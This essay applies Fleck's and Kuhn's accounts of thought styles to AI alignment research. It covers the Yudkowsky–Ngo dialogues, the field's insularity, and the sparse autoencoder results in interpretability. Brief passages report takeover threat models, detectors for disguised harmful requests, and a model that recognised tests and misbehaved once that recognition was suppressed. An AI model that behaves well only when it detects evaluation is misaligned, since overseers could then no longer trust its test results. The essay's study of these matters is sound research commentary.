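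Davidson thought partial failures of translation don't show that people have different concepts either. Suppose a ketch sails past and a friend with good eyesight says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both boats have a smaller mast towards the stern, in front of the rudder post on a ketch and behind it on a yawl. The friend may have misjudged where the mast stands, or he may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. A listener can only decide by assuming that he is right about most other things. She could always attribute more of the difference to his beliefs and less to his words, so no single remark proves that his concepts differ from hers.

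Davidson's argument defeats the claim that two thought styles could be wholly closed to each other, and Fleck's own practice counts against it too. Fleck found it hard to match what Joseph Löw wrote about phosphorus in urine in 1815 with the modern concept, but he could still identify common "motifs", such as a special connection with fire and smell. But Davidson's argument doesn't show that differences in meaning are small or easy to find. The two physicists who understood Ohm's law differently would have had no trouble translating each other until somebody tried a very high voltage. The argument also doesn't address disagreements about standards, which people can have in a language they fully share.

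Kuhn replied in the early 1980s that critics like Davidson had confused translating a language with learning it. French speakers use *doux* for honey, wool, a bland soup, a tender memory and a gentle slope. An English translator needs a different word each time, so English readers can't see that French speakers regard these as one quality. An English speaker can still learn French and use *doux* correctly. Kuhn said the same of the old chemistry. A historian can often work out that "dephlogisticated air" was oxygen, but if she substitutes the modern word, her readers can't see why the chemist gave related names to things now considered unrelated. She has to learn his vocabulary and then teach it to them.

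The reply defends the idea of incommensurability but makes it less alarming. If a historian can learn to think in the terms of an abandoned chemical theory, she can understand the questions it asked, though this may take her months of reading.

### Popper's objection

Karl Popper believed that people can break out of a framework whenever they try. "The Myth of the Framework" sets out his wider case against the idea that people can argue fruitfully only if they already agree on fundamentals. He retold Herodotus's story about the Persian king Darius, who asked some Greeks what payment would persuade them to eat their dead fathers. They said nothing would. With the Greeks listening through an interpreter, Darius then asked some Callatiae, who did eat their dead fathers, what they would take to burn them, as the Greeks did. They cried out in horror. Neither group changed its mind, but Popper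 thought such encounters teach people that some of what they thought was natural is custom. He also thought that people with very different frameworks learn more from an argument than people who agree, even if they enjoy it less.

Popper seems right that people can get out of a framing, but wrong that they only have to try. The chess players who missed the shorter mate were trying to find it, but they needed the experimenters to move a bishop before they could see it. The Greeks in the story also needed a king, an interpreter and the Callatiae to show them an alternative.

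### Dąmbska and the puzzle of self-reference

Izydora Dąmbska, a philosopher of the Lvov-Warsaw school, attacked Fleck's relativism in the 1930s in an article on whether natural science must assume that different people have similar sensations. This is a serious question for Fleck, because if training changes what people perceive, it is hard to see how observers with different training could check each other's reports. One possible answer is that only their verdicts need to match. Two technicians who sort the same tubes into cloudy and clear can check each other's work even if cloudiness looks different to each of them.

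Fleck's published reply of 1938 went further. He held that when a view seems true to people, this is a sign of their education, not of a match with an independent reality. This raises the question of whether Fleck's belief in his own theory was also only a sign of his education.

Fleck held that the same thought cannot be true for one collective and false for another, because members of different collectives would not be thinking the same thought. Taken strictly, this means that Dąmbska could not have contradicted him unless they shared a thought style. Either they did, and people within a single style can disagree about whether thought styles determine truth, or they didn't, and he had no reason to answer her.

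Fleck could have avoided the problem by claiming less. A linguist can describe English grammar in English, and a person can describe one thought style while relying on another. Fleck had more than one to rely on, since he was a laboratory bacteriologist who also read old medicine and had contact with philosophers in Lvov. That would have helped him notice what his laboratory colleagues took for granted. On this weaker view, his theory is the product of a thought style and may still be right or wrong, just as the serologists' belief about their test was. But he would have to give up his remark that people are hardly ever conscious of their thought style, at least for people who have more than one.

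### Working together without agreeing

Fleck explained where new ideas come from by pointing to people who belong to several thought collectives, although he thought most such people keep each collective's ideas separate. Someone may comfortably hold contradictory beliefs by treating one as faith and the other as knowledge. When an idea crosses over, the new collective may revere it, ridicule it or make something useful of it, and usually changes it in the process. His example of how much an idea can change was "race", which moved from natural science into politics.

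Fleck also saw misunderstanding as a source of novelty. A listener who slightly misunderstands an idea may use it in a way that would never have occurred to the speaker. Geoffrey Chew did a deliberate version of this when he kept Feynman diagrams but rejected the theory behind them. Fleck gave no way to tell a fruitful misunderstanding from an ordinary mistake, except waiting to see what came of it.

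Fleck was pessimistic about deliberate attempts to explain a style to outsiders. A specialist can create partial understanding by simplifying and distorting the content, but Fleck called this propaganda, not argument. The American historian Peter Galison took a more favourable view of simplification in *Image and Logic* (1997), a history of the instruments of particle physics. He compared theorists, experimenters and engineers to peoples who trade using a pidgin, a language with just enough words for the exchange. They can agree on the terms of a trade while disagreeing about what the goods mean. In the American wartime radar laboratories, physicists and engineers had to find common ways of calculating how microwaves pass through metal pipes. Galison argued that Julian Schwinger learned from the engineers to work with a component's inputs and outputs, and that this habit later helped him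 in quantum electrodynamics.

A trading zone doesn't require shared foundations, but it does require something both sides want. The physicists and engineers both wanted a radar set, and they could test whether it detected aircraft. People arguing over whether a danger is real have less of a shared goal to work toward.

### The Yudkowsky–Ngo dialogues

In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, held a series of text conversations about how hard alignment would be. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute moderated. Ngo and Yudkowsky published the transcripts nearly unedited, so readers can follow the disagreement between their framings almost line by line.

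Yudkowsky argued that someone would have to use a very capable AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. He thought an AI could do something that difficult only by searching effectively for actions that lead to a chosen outcome, which he called consequentialism. He also thought a strong enough search was dangerous whatever its purpose. Ngo thought AI might become far better than people at science while remaining weak at pursuing goals in the world, and could then help with alignment in time.

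Some of their differences were about facts.

| Question | Yudkowsky in 2021 | Ngo in 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How did the language model GPT-3 work? | It had memorised a great many shallow patterns | Memorising more and more patterns leads gradually to understanding |
| Will AI transform the economy for years before it becomes dangerous? | Probably not | Quite possibly |
| Will governments prepare? | Most likely no better than for the 2007 mortgage crisis | Probably with as much competent effort as they put into fighting Covid |

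Ordinary evidence could change their minds on such questions. Later that month, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* set out Ngo's own case, and others commented on it. Yudkowsky thought a ban on advanced AI would take international cooperation on the scale of the Second World War. Carl Shulman, another researcher, pointed out that all the most advanced chips depend on one supply chain, which runs through a single Dutch maker of lithography machines, ASML. Yudkowsky then lowered his estimate to the scale of the First World War. He and Shulman agreed that the world could not replace ASML in two years but could in ten.

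Other evidence that looks relevant, such as an AI proving a major theorem, would not have favored either Yudkowsky's view or Ngo's. Ngo expected AI to surpass people at proving theorems before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that his view also allowed for an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before the world ended.

They also lost time to a misunderstanding about the word "miracle". Yudkowsky had said people should stay ready for one, which Ngo took to mean an event of negligible probability. Yudkowsky meant a favourable surprise that his model did not predict, and he put the chance that one would save the world below ten per cent. Within a few minutes of clearing this up, Ngo said he was much less sure how far they disagreed about the way AI systems think.

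### What would count as an argument

Their dispute about standards was harder to settle. It came to a head over expected utility theory, on which Yudkowsky based much of his case. According to the theory, a rational agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σ P(o|a)U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is how much the agent values an outcome, and P(o|a) is how likely the action makes it. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about what would show that the theory applies to future AI. Ngo asked for successful predictions that people had made with it in advance. A theory this deep should have produced some, he thought, and people easily overrate a theory that fits what they already know. Yudkowsky replied that it predicts that people want some things more than others and act on what they expect to happen. Such predictions seem worthless only because they are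 so familiar. The world offers just two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and human beings, and he thought that anyone who refused to reason from them would end up relying on some other theory without admitting it.

In probability theory, evidence multiplies the odds on a theory over a rival by the probability of the evidence if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that expected utility theory gives a 99 per cent chance that people want some things more than others, and a rival theory gives 98. Observing that they do multiplies the odds by 1.01. The calculation doesn't include when somebody made the prediction, which supports Yudkowsky. But almost any theory of behaviour would predict the same thing, so the observation hardly favours his, which supports Ngo. Making a prediction in advance mainly keeps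 people from inventing a flattering ratio afterwards. Expected utility theory does have rivals, and experiments since the 1950s have shown that people's choices between gambles often break its rules, though Yudkowsky claimed only that minds follow it roughly.

Each man noticed where the other's view was poorly supported, much as Fleck would have expected. Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo had demanded advance predictions from Paul Christiano's essay on the pace of AI progress, whose arguments Ngo considered strong. Ngo thought Yudkowsky was selecting pessimistic interpretations of how governments had handled Covid. Yudkowsky cited American regulators stopping hospitals from using their own tests, while Ngo cited many countries imposing lockdowns of unprecedented severity. Neither denied the other's example, but they disagreed about which one a government's response to AI would resemble. Kuhn would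 have recognised each man's answer as a trained judgement of similarity.

In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky looked for a test of their disagreement, but the question of fact became a question of standards. Ngo asked about a future language model that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky said it could do so by repeating points from the internet, without being able to do science. Ngo inferred that AI-written papers passing peer review wouldn't settle the matter either, because Yudkowsky didn't trust the reviewers. Ngo called this position reasonable enough, but said it made tests on which their predictions differed harder to find.

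### Must a reader do the exercises?

Yudkowsky also said that when he looked at a cat, he saw a system that finds movements that end in a caught mouse, and he wondered how anyone could fail to see it. Ngo said that he saw something, but didn't know how well it matched Yudkowsky's concept. Yudkowsky compared the problem to Richard Feynman's story about students who had learned that light reflected from "a medium with an index" is polarised, but didn't realise that this applied to sunlight on water.

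He suspected that people could learn to see the pattern only by working through examples. He said that it "might take doing homework exercises", later called this a guess, and admitted that he did not know which exercises to set. He recalled that two examples, human intelligence and evolution, had not been enough for him, and that the idea became clear when he added a third, from a story he had written about a time machine. He also thought that his years of essays had mostly given readers a vague sense of how to reason, instead of the principles he had meant to teach.

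He did suggest one kind of exercise, in which you take an agent whose choices seem to break expected utility theory and work out how to drain its money. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap to a drink they prefer. They start with juice and pay to swap it for coffee, then tea, then juice again. They now have the drink they started with and are three pence poorer.

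A student who had solved a few dozen of these exercises might begin to see expected utility in all sorts of behaviour, as Bernoulli saw a pendulum in a leaking tank. But Bernoulli's comparison predicted the water's speed, which anyone could measure. The drinks exercise shows how an agent with circular preferences can lose money. It doesn't show that training will produce AI systems without such preferences, or that those systems will pursue outcomes in the world. Exercises like this could teach people to see a pattern whether or not it exists, and a student would find it hard to tell which from her own experience. So Yudkowsky may have been right about how people come to share his view, but this isn't evidence that the view is correct.

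### Costly or unreachable?

Nobody had written the exercises, so Ngo never did them, but he could still describe Yudkowsky's view. In the second session he summarised Yudkowsky's argument and accepted a correction to one phrase, and Soares called the summary good. Yudkowsky found it harder to summarise Ngo's position. Early on, he doubted that he could do it without caricature, and during the argument about predictions he said he would have more trouble than usual because he found "epistemic helplessness" painful to type. At the end of the third session, Ngo thought he had a reasonable outline of Yudkowsky's views. They had not changed his mind much, though he expected to shift somewhat once he had absorbed them.

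Yudkowsky could say that Ngo had learned to state the view without learning to see things that way, like Feynman's students before they looked at the water. It took three long conversations with a patient moderator, but Ngo had reached the question of whether any effective planner is dangerous, and could say what would follow if the answer were yes.

Kuhn's own history counts against the stronger claim that training puts some questions out of reach altogether. Copernicus learned Ptolemy's astronomy and Lavoisier learned the chemistry of phlogiston. If their training had put the new questions out of reach, neither could have asked them. Nor can anyone defend the claim by giving an example of a question that nobody has ever reached, because giving the example would require reaching it.

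Training still makes some questions difficult, and how difficult depends on the obstacle. Yudkowsky and Ngo cleared up what "miracle" meant in minutes by asking. A historian may need months to learn an old vocabulary. Standards are the hardest to change by argument, because each side has to judge the case for new standards by the ones it already has. For a person with limited time, enough difficulty has much the same effect as impossibility, as it did for the chess players who missed a mate they were good enough to play.

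## How well the accounts fit small alignment communities

Someone trained in computational complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers, can tell where a new paper fits in the field without knowing who wrote it. The paper proves one of a few familiar kinds of result, and she knows from her training what such results are for. Adam Shimi, a researcher who has studied how alignment research works, found that he couldn't do this with alignment. He relied mainly on the author's name and a few keywords, from which he could usually tell which school a new post came from. Most schools belonged to one researcher or laboratory, such as Paul Christiano or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

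### A field organised around people

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late 2025 report in Transformer, traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI 25 years earlier. Many prominent researchers credit his essays and Harry Potter fan fiction with helping them decide to join the field, much as Schrödinger's book led Watson to phage research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and describes how the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned these philosophical concerns into a technical agenda of five problems.

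Newcomers to conceptual alignment research have had few places to train. According to *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research*, the field is much harder to enter than experimental safety research. When the post appeared, MIRI no longer seemed to be offering internships or its workshops for computer scientists. People who tried theoretical work and failed would also have learned little that another employer wanted. A commenter replied that MIRI had run internships and still did not know how to produce theorists efficiently, because nobody knew which skills to teach.

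Much of the discussion happens on two websites, LessWrong and the more selective Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, people must earn "significant trust" from its members, usually by posting good alignment work on LessWrong. The moderators say a job in alignment is not enough.

Funding has worked in a similar way. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), John Wentworth passes on a fund manager's account of how people win grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. Few applicants managed to show in the application itself that they understood the problem and had a real strategy. The rest needed either a reference from someone the managers trusted or public writing, such as LessWrong posts. Wentworth expected most newcomers to need the writing.

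Fleck's newcomers also worked their way in from an outer circle, but they began with popular books that left out the specialists' doubts. Someone who posts a question on LessWrong will often get a reply from a specialist, so she may learn early that specialists disagree. But Wentworth warns that experienced researchers ignore most posts they don't find promising, partly because there are too many to answer. As with Kuhn's silence about instruments, a lack of replies may lead her to conclude that a topic is unimportant when nobody had time to discuss it.

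### Two accounts of an insular field

In a 2024 study of the field in the journal *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argued that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources), the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. According to Princeton CITP, a research centre where Ahmed presented the work, they examined online community-building through forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

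The study opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a reading group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and takes a job building language models. Her path from the outer circle to the inner one is almost exactly the one Fleck described. Prize competitions also pass on a framing directly, because whoever sets the question decides what counts as a problem before anyone enters.

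Ahmed and her colleagues chose sites where the community recruits, advises and rewards people, which is where it should look most united. They also mostly left out rival communities, such as AI ethics researchers. They therefore can't show that AI safety is more closed than other young fields.

The study has had a mixed reception. It appeared in a special issue on AI and power, whose introduction argues that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what computer scientists can publish. Hendrix (2024) quotes that introduction in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* uses the study in its own criticism of the field. On LessWrong, one reader of the introduction couldn't work out what the main finding was.

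Transformer reached a similar view through interviews. Its report describes researchers and funders who work in the same few buildings in London and the San Francisco Bay Area and often live with or date one another. Alex Altair, who had been vetting applicants for a new research team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. One common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Transformer's primary funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has also given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Transformer therefore has a reason to avoid criticizing the field, which makes its criticism more credible than praise would have been.

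These ties could help a framing spread, but they don't show that one did. Friends can disagree, and neither Ahmed's group nor Transformer compared what people believed before and after they joined.

### Alex Turner's list of mistakes

When Alex Turner finished his doctorate in 2022, he published a list of the mistakes he had made during it. One was deferring to respected researchers. If a comment by one of them confused him, he assumed he had misread it. He agreed that people should think for themselves, but it did not occur to him that a respected researcher might be obviously wrong. He had also spent years studying subjects like topology, partly because he felt he was in debt until he knew as much as people like Yudkowsky and Christiano.

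In 2019 another researcher, Daniel Filan, suggested that Turner put together an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem. Turner told himself that he should read more papers first, and went back to proving theorems, which was more comfortable. He later called that reason a rationalisation and thought he should have left those topics much earlier.

In the spring of 2022, Quintin Pope brought Turner a new theory. It began with the question of why neuroscientists, who understand the brain's reward system, don't stimulate their own. After a few days Turner noticed that he expected Pope to be broadly right but had not let himself think so, because believing that anyone could solve alignment seemed insufficiently sceptical. He gave the idea about a 5 per cent chance of leading fairly directly to a solution, and decided that this was worth risking some of his reputation. Fleck thought every collective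 has a mood, and the mood in Turner's circle apparently made hope seem naive.

Turner wrote this within months of the events, whereas Wassermann waited fifteen years. But Turner had just taken up a rival approach, and people who change sides have a reason to describe their old views as deference. He noticed that after adopting Pope's theory he became more pessimistic about the older approaches, although the theory gave him no specific objection to them. He suspected that he had been clinging to them because they gave him hope. Fleck would have said instead that people easily see what is arbitrary in a style once they are outside it.

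One reader replied that most of these "mistakes" are a normal part of doctoral study. When a beginner finds an expert's claim confusing, the beginner has usually misunderstood, so it makes sense to defer at first and less with experience. The reader also thought that wanting to impress the teacher works pretty well early on, and that taking Pope seriously after only a few days was a success.

The reply is right about subjects in which experience makes people more accurate. A physics student can check her progress on exercises with known answers, but an alignment student has few such exercises, so his growing confidence may show only that he has learned what senior researchers find convincing. Pope, commenting on the same list, described a pull towards work that one can defend within a senior researcher's framing. Someone who gives in to that pull will seem to be improving, at least to that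 researcher.

The case also fits Polanyi's picture of master and apprentice rather badly. Turner had changed doctoral advisers so he could work on AI safety, and neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano supervised his thesis. He could defer to them from a distance by reading their work.

### The argument over "preparadigmatic"

Alignment researchers often call their field preparadigmatic, though a participant in one LessWrong discussion suspected that most of them had not read Kuhn. Wentworth quotes Kuhn on optics before Newton, when each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and addressed rival schools as much as nature. He thinks alignment is in the same position, and that researchers should therefore put a lot of effort into explaining their framings (he calls them "frames"), tools and strategies to one another. He considers this a necessary step towards an eventual paradigm.

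Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks this is misguided. For Kuhn, a paradigm wins because it does better than its competitors at solving a few problems that people in the field already consider acute. Researchers will not create one by explaining their framings until everybody settles on an average. Kwa counted five clusters of alignment researchers, from MIRI's Nate Soares to academics who study the insides of neural networks. He advised people to find out which problems all five clusters consider important, and then solve one using their own methods.

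Kwa is closer to Kuhn's text, and the example of the phage group supports him, since Lwoff did not convert its members by explaining what he had learned from ciliates. But Kwa's advice works only if the rival clusters would recognise a solution when they saw one. In a case like the dispute between Yudkowsky and Ngo, people may have to explain their standards before any result can persuade the other side.

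Kwa also doubts Kuhn's theory itself, because he finds no clear support for it beyond the case studies in Kuhn's book. He wants a study that defines terms such as "normal science" precisely and tests them on data from the 1960s onwards. His complaint is fair, and it applies even more strongly to Fleck. Kwa also argues that Kuhn mostly described sciences that aim at discovery, whose members can disagree about what counts as an explanation. AI safety researchers want to produce one particular thing, a superintelligence that is good for humanity, so he thinks they largely agree on the goal but are confused about how to reach it.

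But "good for humanity" can mean many things. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider what they see as the simplest definition of the field, which includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that even this definition conflicts with how AI safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their work. Shimi doubted that alignment should have a single paradigm. He thought an early one might fix what "AIs" and "well-behaved" mean before anyone understood the problem well enough to choose.

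### Which parts are present and which are missing

The phage group is a useful comparison because it was also small and young and had admired leaders.

| | Phage group | Conceptual alignment research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Popular writing that attracted recruits | *What Is Life?* | Yudkowsky's essays and fiction |
| Entry to the inner circle | A mathematics test, then a summer course | The trust of existing members |
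| Leading figures | Delbrück and Luria, with a common programme | Several, with rival agendas |
| Shared materials | Seven phages and one strain of bacteria | None that every school uses |
| Exemplar that everyone accepts | Counting viruses by the holes they make | None |

The first three rows fit Fleck's account well. Alignment also has what he called slogans, since terms like "agent" and "inner goal" bring assumptions with them. Kuhn's account depends on exemplars, but each alignment school has only its own. A student who learns to find the flaw in an agent's preferences and use it to drain the agent's money has learned an exemplar from Yudkowsky's school, but people in another school may not think the exercise has much to do with AI.

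Without shared exemplars, people need some other way to decide whose work is good. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant suggested that alignment researchers do this much as Google's PageRank algorithm ranks web pages. Each person's standing depends on the approval of others, weighted by their own standing:

sᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ

Here sᵢ is researcher i's standing, and wᵢⱼ is the share of researcher j's approval that goes to i. Suppose two senior researchers each give 80 per cent of their approval to the other and 20 per cent to a newcomer, who divides hers equally between them. If the standings add up to 1, each senior researcher has 0.42 and the newcomer has 0.17. If the seniors each gave her half of their approval instead, all three would have 0.33.

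The equation has no term for whether a researcher is right, so if the newcomer proves something important, her standing rises only if the others recognise it. Another participant objected to promoting signals so far removed from reality, and the first replied that all collaborative research depends on social judgement. Serology depends on it too, but serologists had to change their judgements when the Wassermann test worked with ox heart.

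Theory without experiments seems to have few passive elements like that one, though this is an inference from how the field works, not a measurement. Alex Turner's theorems about power-seeking were passive once he had chosen his definitions, but he could not prove whether they mattered for alignment. *Disagreements about Alignment* similarly argues that research on present systems may never bring supporters of rival strategies together if their predictions differ only for systems that don't exist yet.

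The shortage of passive elements need not be permanent. Once language models were capable enough, researchers could measure whether the models pursued their reward, a question people had previously addressed mainly by argument.

### Mechanistic interpretability as a contrast

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. Many interpretability researchers share concerns, funders and forums with conceptual researchers, but they can run experiments.

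Early on, they found that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. Two neurons, for example, can hold three features as arrows 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2)

Every feature changes the first neuron's activity, so nobody can interpret that neuron on its own. But if only one feature is active at a time, a researcher who knows the arrows can tell which one is active.

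To find the arrows in a real network, researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. A common version represents the network's activity x as a combination of directions from a large dictionary D. It learns the directions and their strengths z by making this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − Dz‖² + λΣzᵢ

The strengths can't be negative. The first term is the error in reproducing x, the second penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between them.

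The method solved a problem the field already recognised and produced further puzzles of the kind Kuhn described. One was shrinkage, in which the method underestimates a feature's strength. If a single feature has a true strength of 3 and λ is 1, the total is smallest at a strength of 2.5. Several teams published corrections.

### Results that nobody wanted

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a language model. These included requests disguised with tricks that the detector had not seen in training. They expected a detector built from a few interpretable features to work better against new tricks than a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the network's activity at one point.

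The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector that used one feature could not fit its training examples. A detector that used about twenty features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new tricks. Retraining the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half of that gap. The team decided to give this line of research a lower priority.

Others found much the same. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched the method's apparent successes with simpler techniques. They admit in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but the method's advantage kept disappearing when they tried hard to find a strong alternative. Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, was a co-author. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested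 the method on artificial data whose true features they knew, and it recovered 9 per cent of them.

Late in 2025 the Google DeepMind team announced a wider change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They said they were disappointed with progress, including their own, towards fully reverse-engineering networks. They had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders reproduced a network's activity for a given number of active features, without knowing what a better score meant. They now want researchers to test their work on tasks with a measurable result.

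Their main example came from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored zero for misbehaviour on existing tests because it often recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activity, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. They found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

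A research community with admired leaders, a favourite method and many eager recruits turned against that method within about two years of its rise. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had blamed the enthusiasm for interpretability on the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. He may have been right about how the enthusiasm began, but the results still counted against the method. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to the new standard, arguing that when interpretability has to compete with simpler methods on measurable tasks, the work that survives is whatever scored well, even if it explains little. The experiments showed that the old method did badly at certain tasks, but they could not show that such tasks are the right measure of understanding, so the choice of standard remains an active element.

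### Does interpretability have a paradigm?

People often call interpretability preparadigmatic too. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that it never was, because it inherited its concepts, methods and standards from neuroscience and earlier research on neural networks. For example, neuroscientists and interpretability researchers both count finding a neuron that responds to a particular person as a contribution. Neuroscientists reported a brain cell that responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston, and interpretability researchers later reported an artificial neuron that responded to Donald Trump. Sharkey sees two "waves" within this paradigm. The first studied single neurons and ended when researchers could not explain why a neuron responded to unrelated things. The second relied on sparse autoencoders and had reached a crisis by 2025, with no agreed definition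 of a feature.

Sharkey had a stake in the diagnosis because he was developing a possible successor, which breaks a network's parameters into separate mechanisms. He concedes that the diagnosis is subjective, and he thinks people could reasonably call interpretability preparadigmatic if it is a branch of machine learning instead of neuroscience. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms*, from 2024, takes the opposite side, using a thought experiment in which neuroscientists' methods, such as switching off one part at a time, fail to reveal how an ordinary computer chip works.

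Whether the field's results can surprise its members matters more than the label. Interpretability has had exemplars that its researchers could test and find inadequate, whether or not those amounted to a paradigm. Kwa doubts Kuhn's value for alignment as a whole but thinks his ideas apply better to interpretability, because researchers there already have systems to study.

Experiments help only if somebody checks them, though. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers as a pilot study. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny and one person did the coding. A new paper also can't cite later replications, which much of the work on sparse autoencoders has had. Still, alignment researchers can't count on other laboratories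 correcting them as soon as they corrected Wassermann's explanation of his test.

### One framing or several?

Researchers who share a thought style should at least agree about which questions make sense, but alignment researchers may not. The contributor who compared forum discussions to crabs in a bucket also agreed that most people doing MIRI-style research think most of the others are going about it all wrong. This is only an impression, but it suggests disagreement even within one of the more distinctive schools.

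In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, which he conducted for the research non-profit FAR.AI between March 2023 and February 2024. He found more disagreement than he had expected. Seven thought the first human-level AI would broadly resemble existing language models, while four thought it would be quite different. Seven accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Some worried more about extreme inequality or a gradual loss of human influence.

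People who share a framing can still disagree about answers, so the replies that rejected the questions are more telling. Several people called McLean's definition of human-level AI a bad one and answered a different question. A handful objected to the whole project because they thought people in AI safety already spend too much time on theories about how their work might help. Gillian Hadfield objected to the common idea that there is a set of "human values" for an AI to learn. She argued that norms come from how people interact, so an AI needs to be able to work out a society's rules as they change.

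The interviews also support part of Fleck's account. Nine people thought the field relied too much on theoretical arguments, especially Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's, eight thought it was too insular, and four thought its members did too little independent thinking. One of those four, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people defer without realising it. But another was Alex Turner, so the interviews and his memoir are not fully separate evidence. A collective whose members complain about deference this often also does not seem unaware of it, although they may notice it mostly in other people.

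McLean warns that his sample is not representative. He looked for people with diverse opinions, which would exaggerate disagreement, and nobody from MIRI was available, which left out a school that many interviewees criticised. Everyone he approached already took seriously the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. If these researchers share a framing, it probably includes that idea, and interviewing only people who take it seriously could not show how much of their other thinking depends on it.

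## Attempts to train researchers without passing on a mentor's framing

In 2022 Adam Shimi tried to train conceptual alignment researchers who would see the problem differently from existing ones. Almost every route into the field went through a mentor who already worked in it. Shimi thought newcomers absorbed their mentors' "ontological commitments", meaning assumptions about what the problem consists of, while still learning the basics. By the time they could choose their own direction, those assumptions had shaped which directions they could see. Fleck believed much the same about experts, but Shimi hoped a different kind of training could prevent it.

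He saw two other obstacles. Many newcomers thought they had to read everything on alignment, or master mathematics, philosophy or machine learning, before they could contribute. Those who started alone got very little feedback, so they struggled to stay motivated or to tell whether their work was relevant. The need for feedback makes his main problem harder to solve, because the people best qualified to give it are the researchers whose assumptions he wanted newcomers to avoid.

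### How Refine worked

Shimi's answer was Refine, a three-month programme at Conjecture, an AI company in London. It ran from August to October 2022, first in France and then in London, with funding from the Long-Term Future Fund. He modelled it on start-up incubators, which help founders develop their own ideas, and wanted it to produce researchers with agendas as distinctive as Wentworth's or Christiano's.

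Five people took part, four from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two had already been deeply involved in alignment, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

The participants spent two weeks reading and debating the history and philosophy of science and how anyone could come to know things about alignment. For the other ten weeks they repeated a cycle. A participant worked out an idea, then discussed its assumptions, its limits and what was interesting about it even if it failed. If the discussion suggested a way to improve the idea, the participant kept working on it. Otherwise they wrote it up and started on another. Shimi expected most ideas to fail, but hoped for what he called productive mistakes, which other people can build on. Dalton's formula for water, HO, would be a good example.

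Shimi was the only mentor. He described himself as a generalist, someone who can see the value and the problems in almost any approach. He hoped that a generalist would pass on fewer commitments while still steering people towards the hard part of the problem. But what counts as the hard part depends on a framing. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi's account of the results, mentions that apart from feedback, the teaching consisted mostly of discussing "Unbounded Atomic Optimization" and "Epistemological Vigilance". These were Shimi's own ideas about why alignment is hard and how researchers can fool themselves about it, so the participants spent three months with his framing, even if they may have avoided inheriting Christiano's.

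### None out of five

A few weeks after the programme ended, two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, which Shimi did not consider radically different from established approaches. Of the other three, one was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. Shimi scored this as zero out of five against his original goal.

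By other measures the programme went well. The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. All of them said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants had a deep understanding of the problem by the end. He added that some participants had already worked in alignment, and that other researchers gave negative feedback.

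Shimi blamed the result on a failure to optimise for the goal, starting with recruitment. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists (the community around LessWrong), so the applicants were alike in many ways. He had no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. If the people in those communities already shared a framing, he had selected for it before anyone met a mentor.

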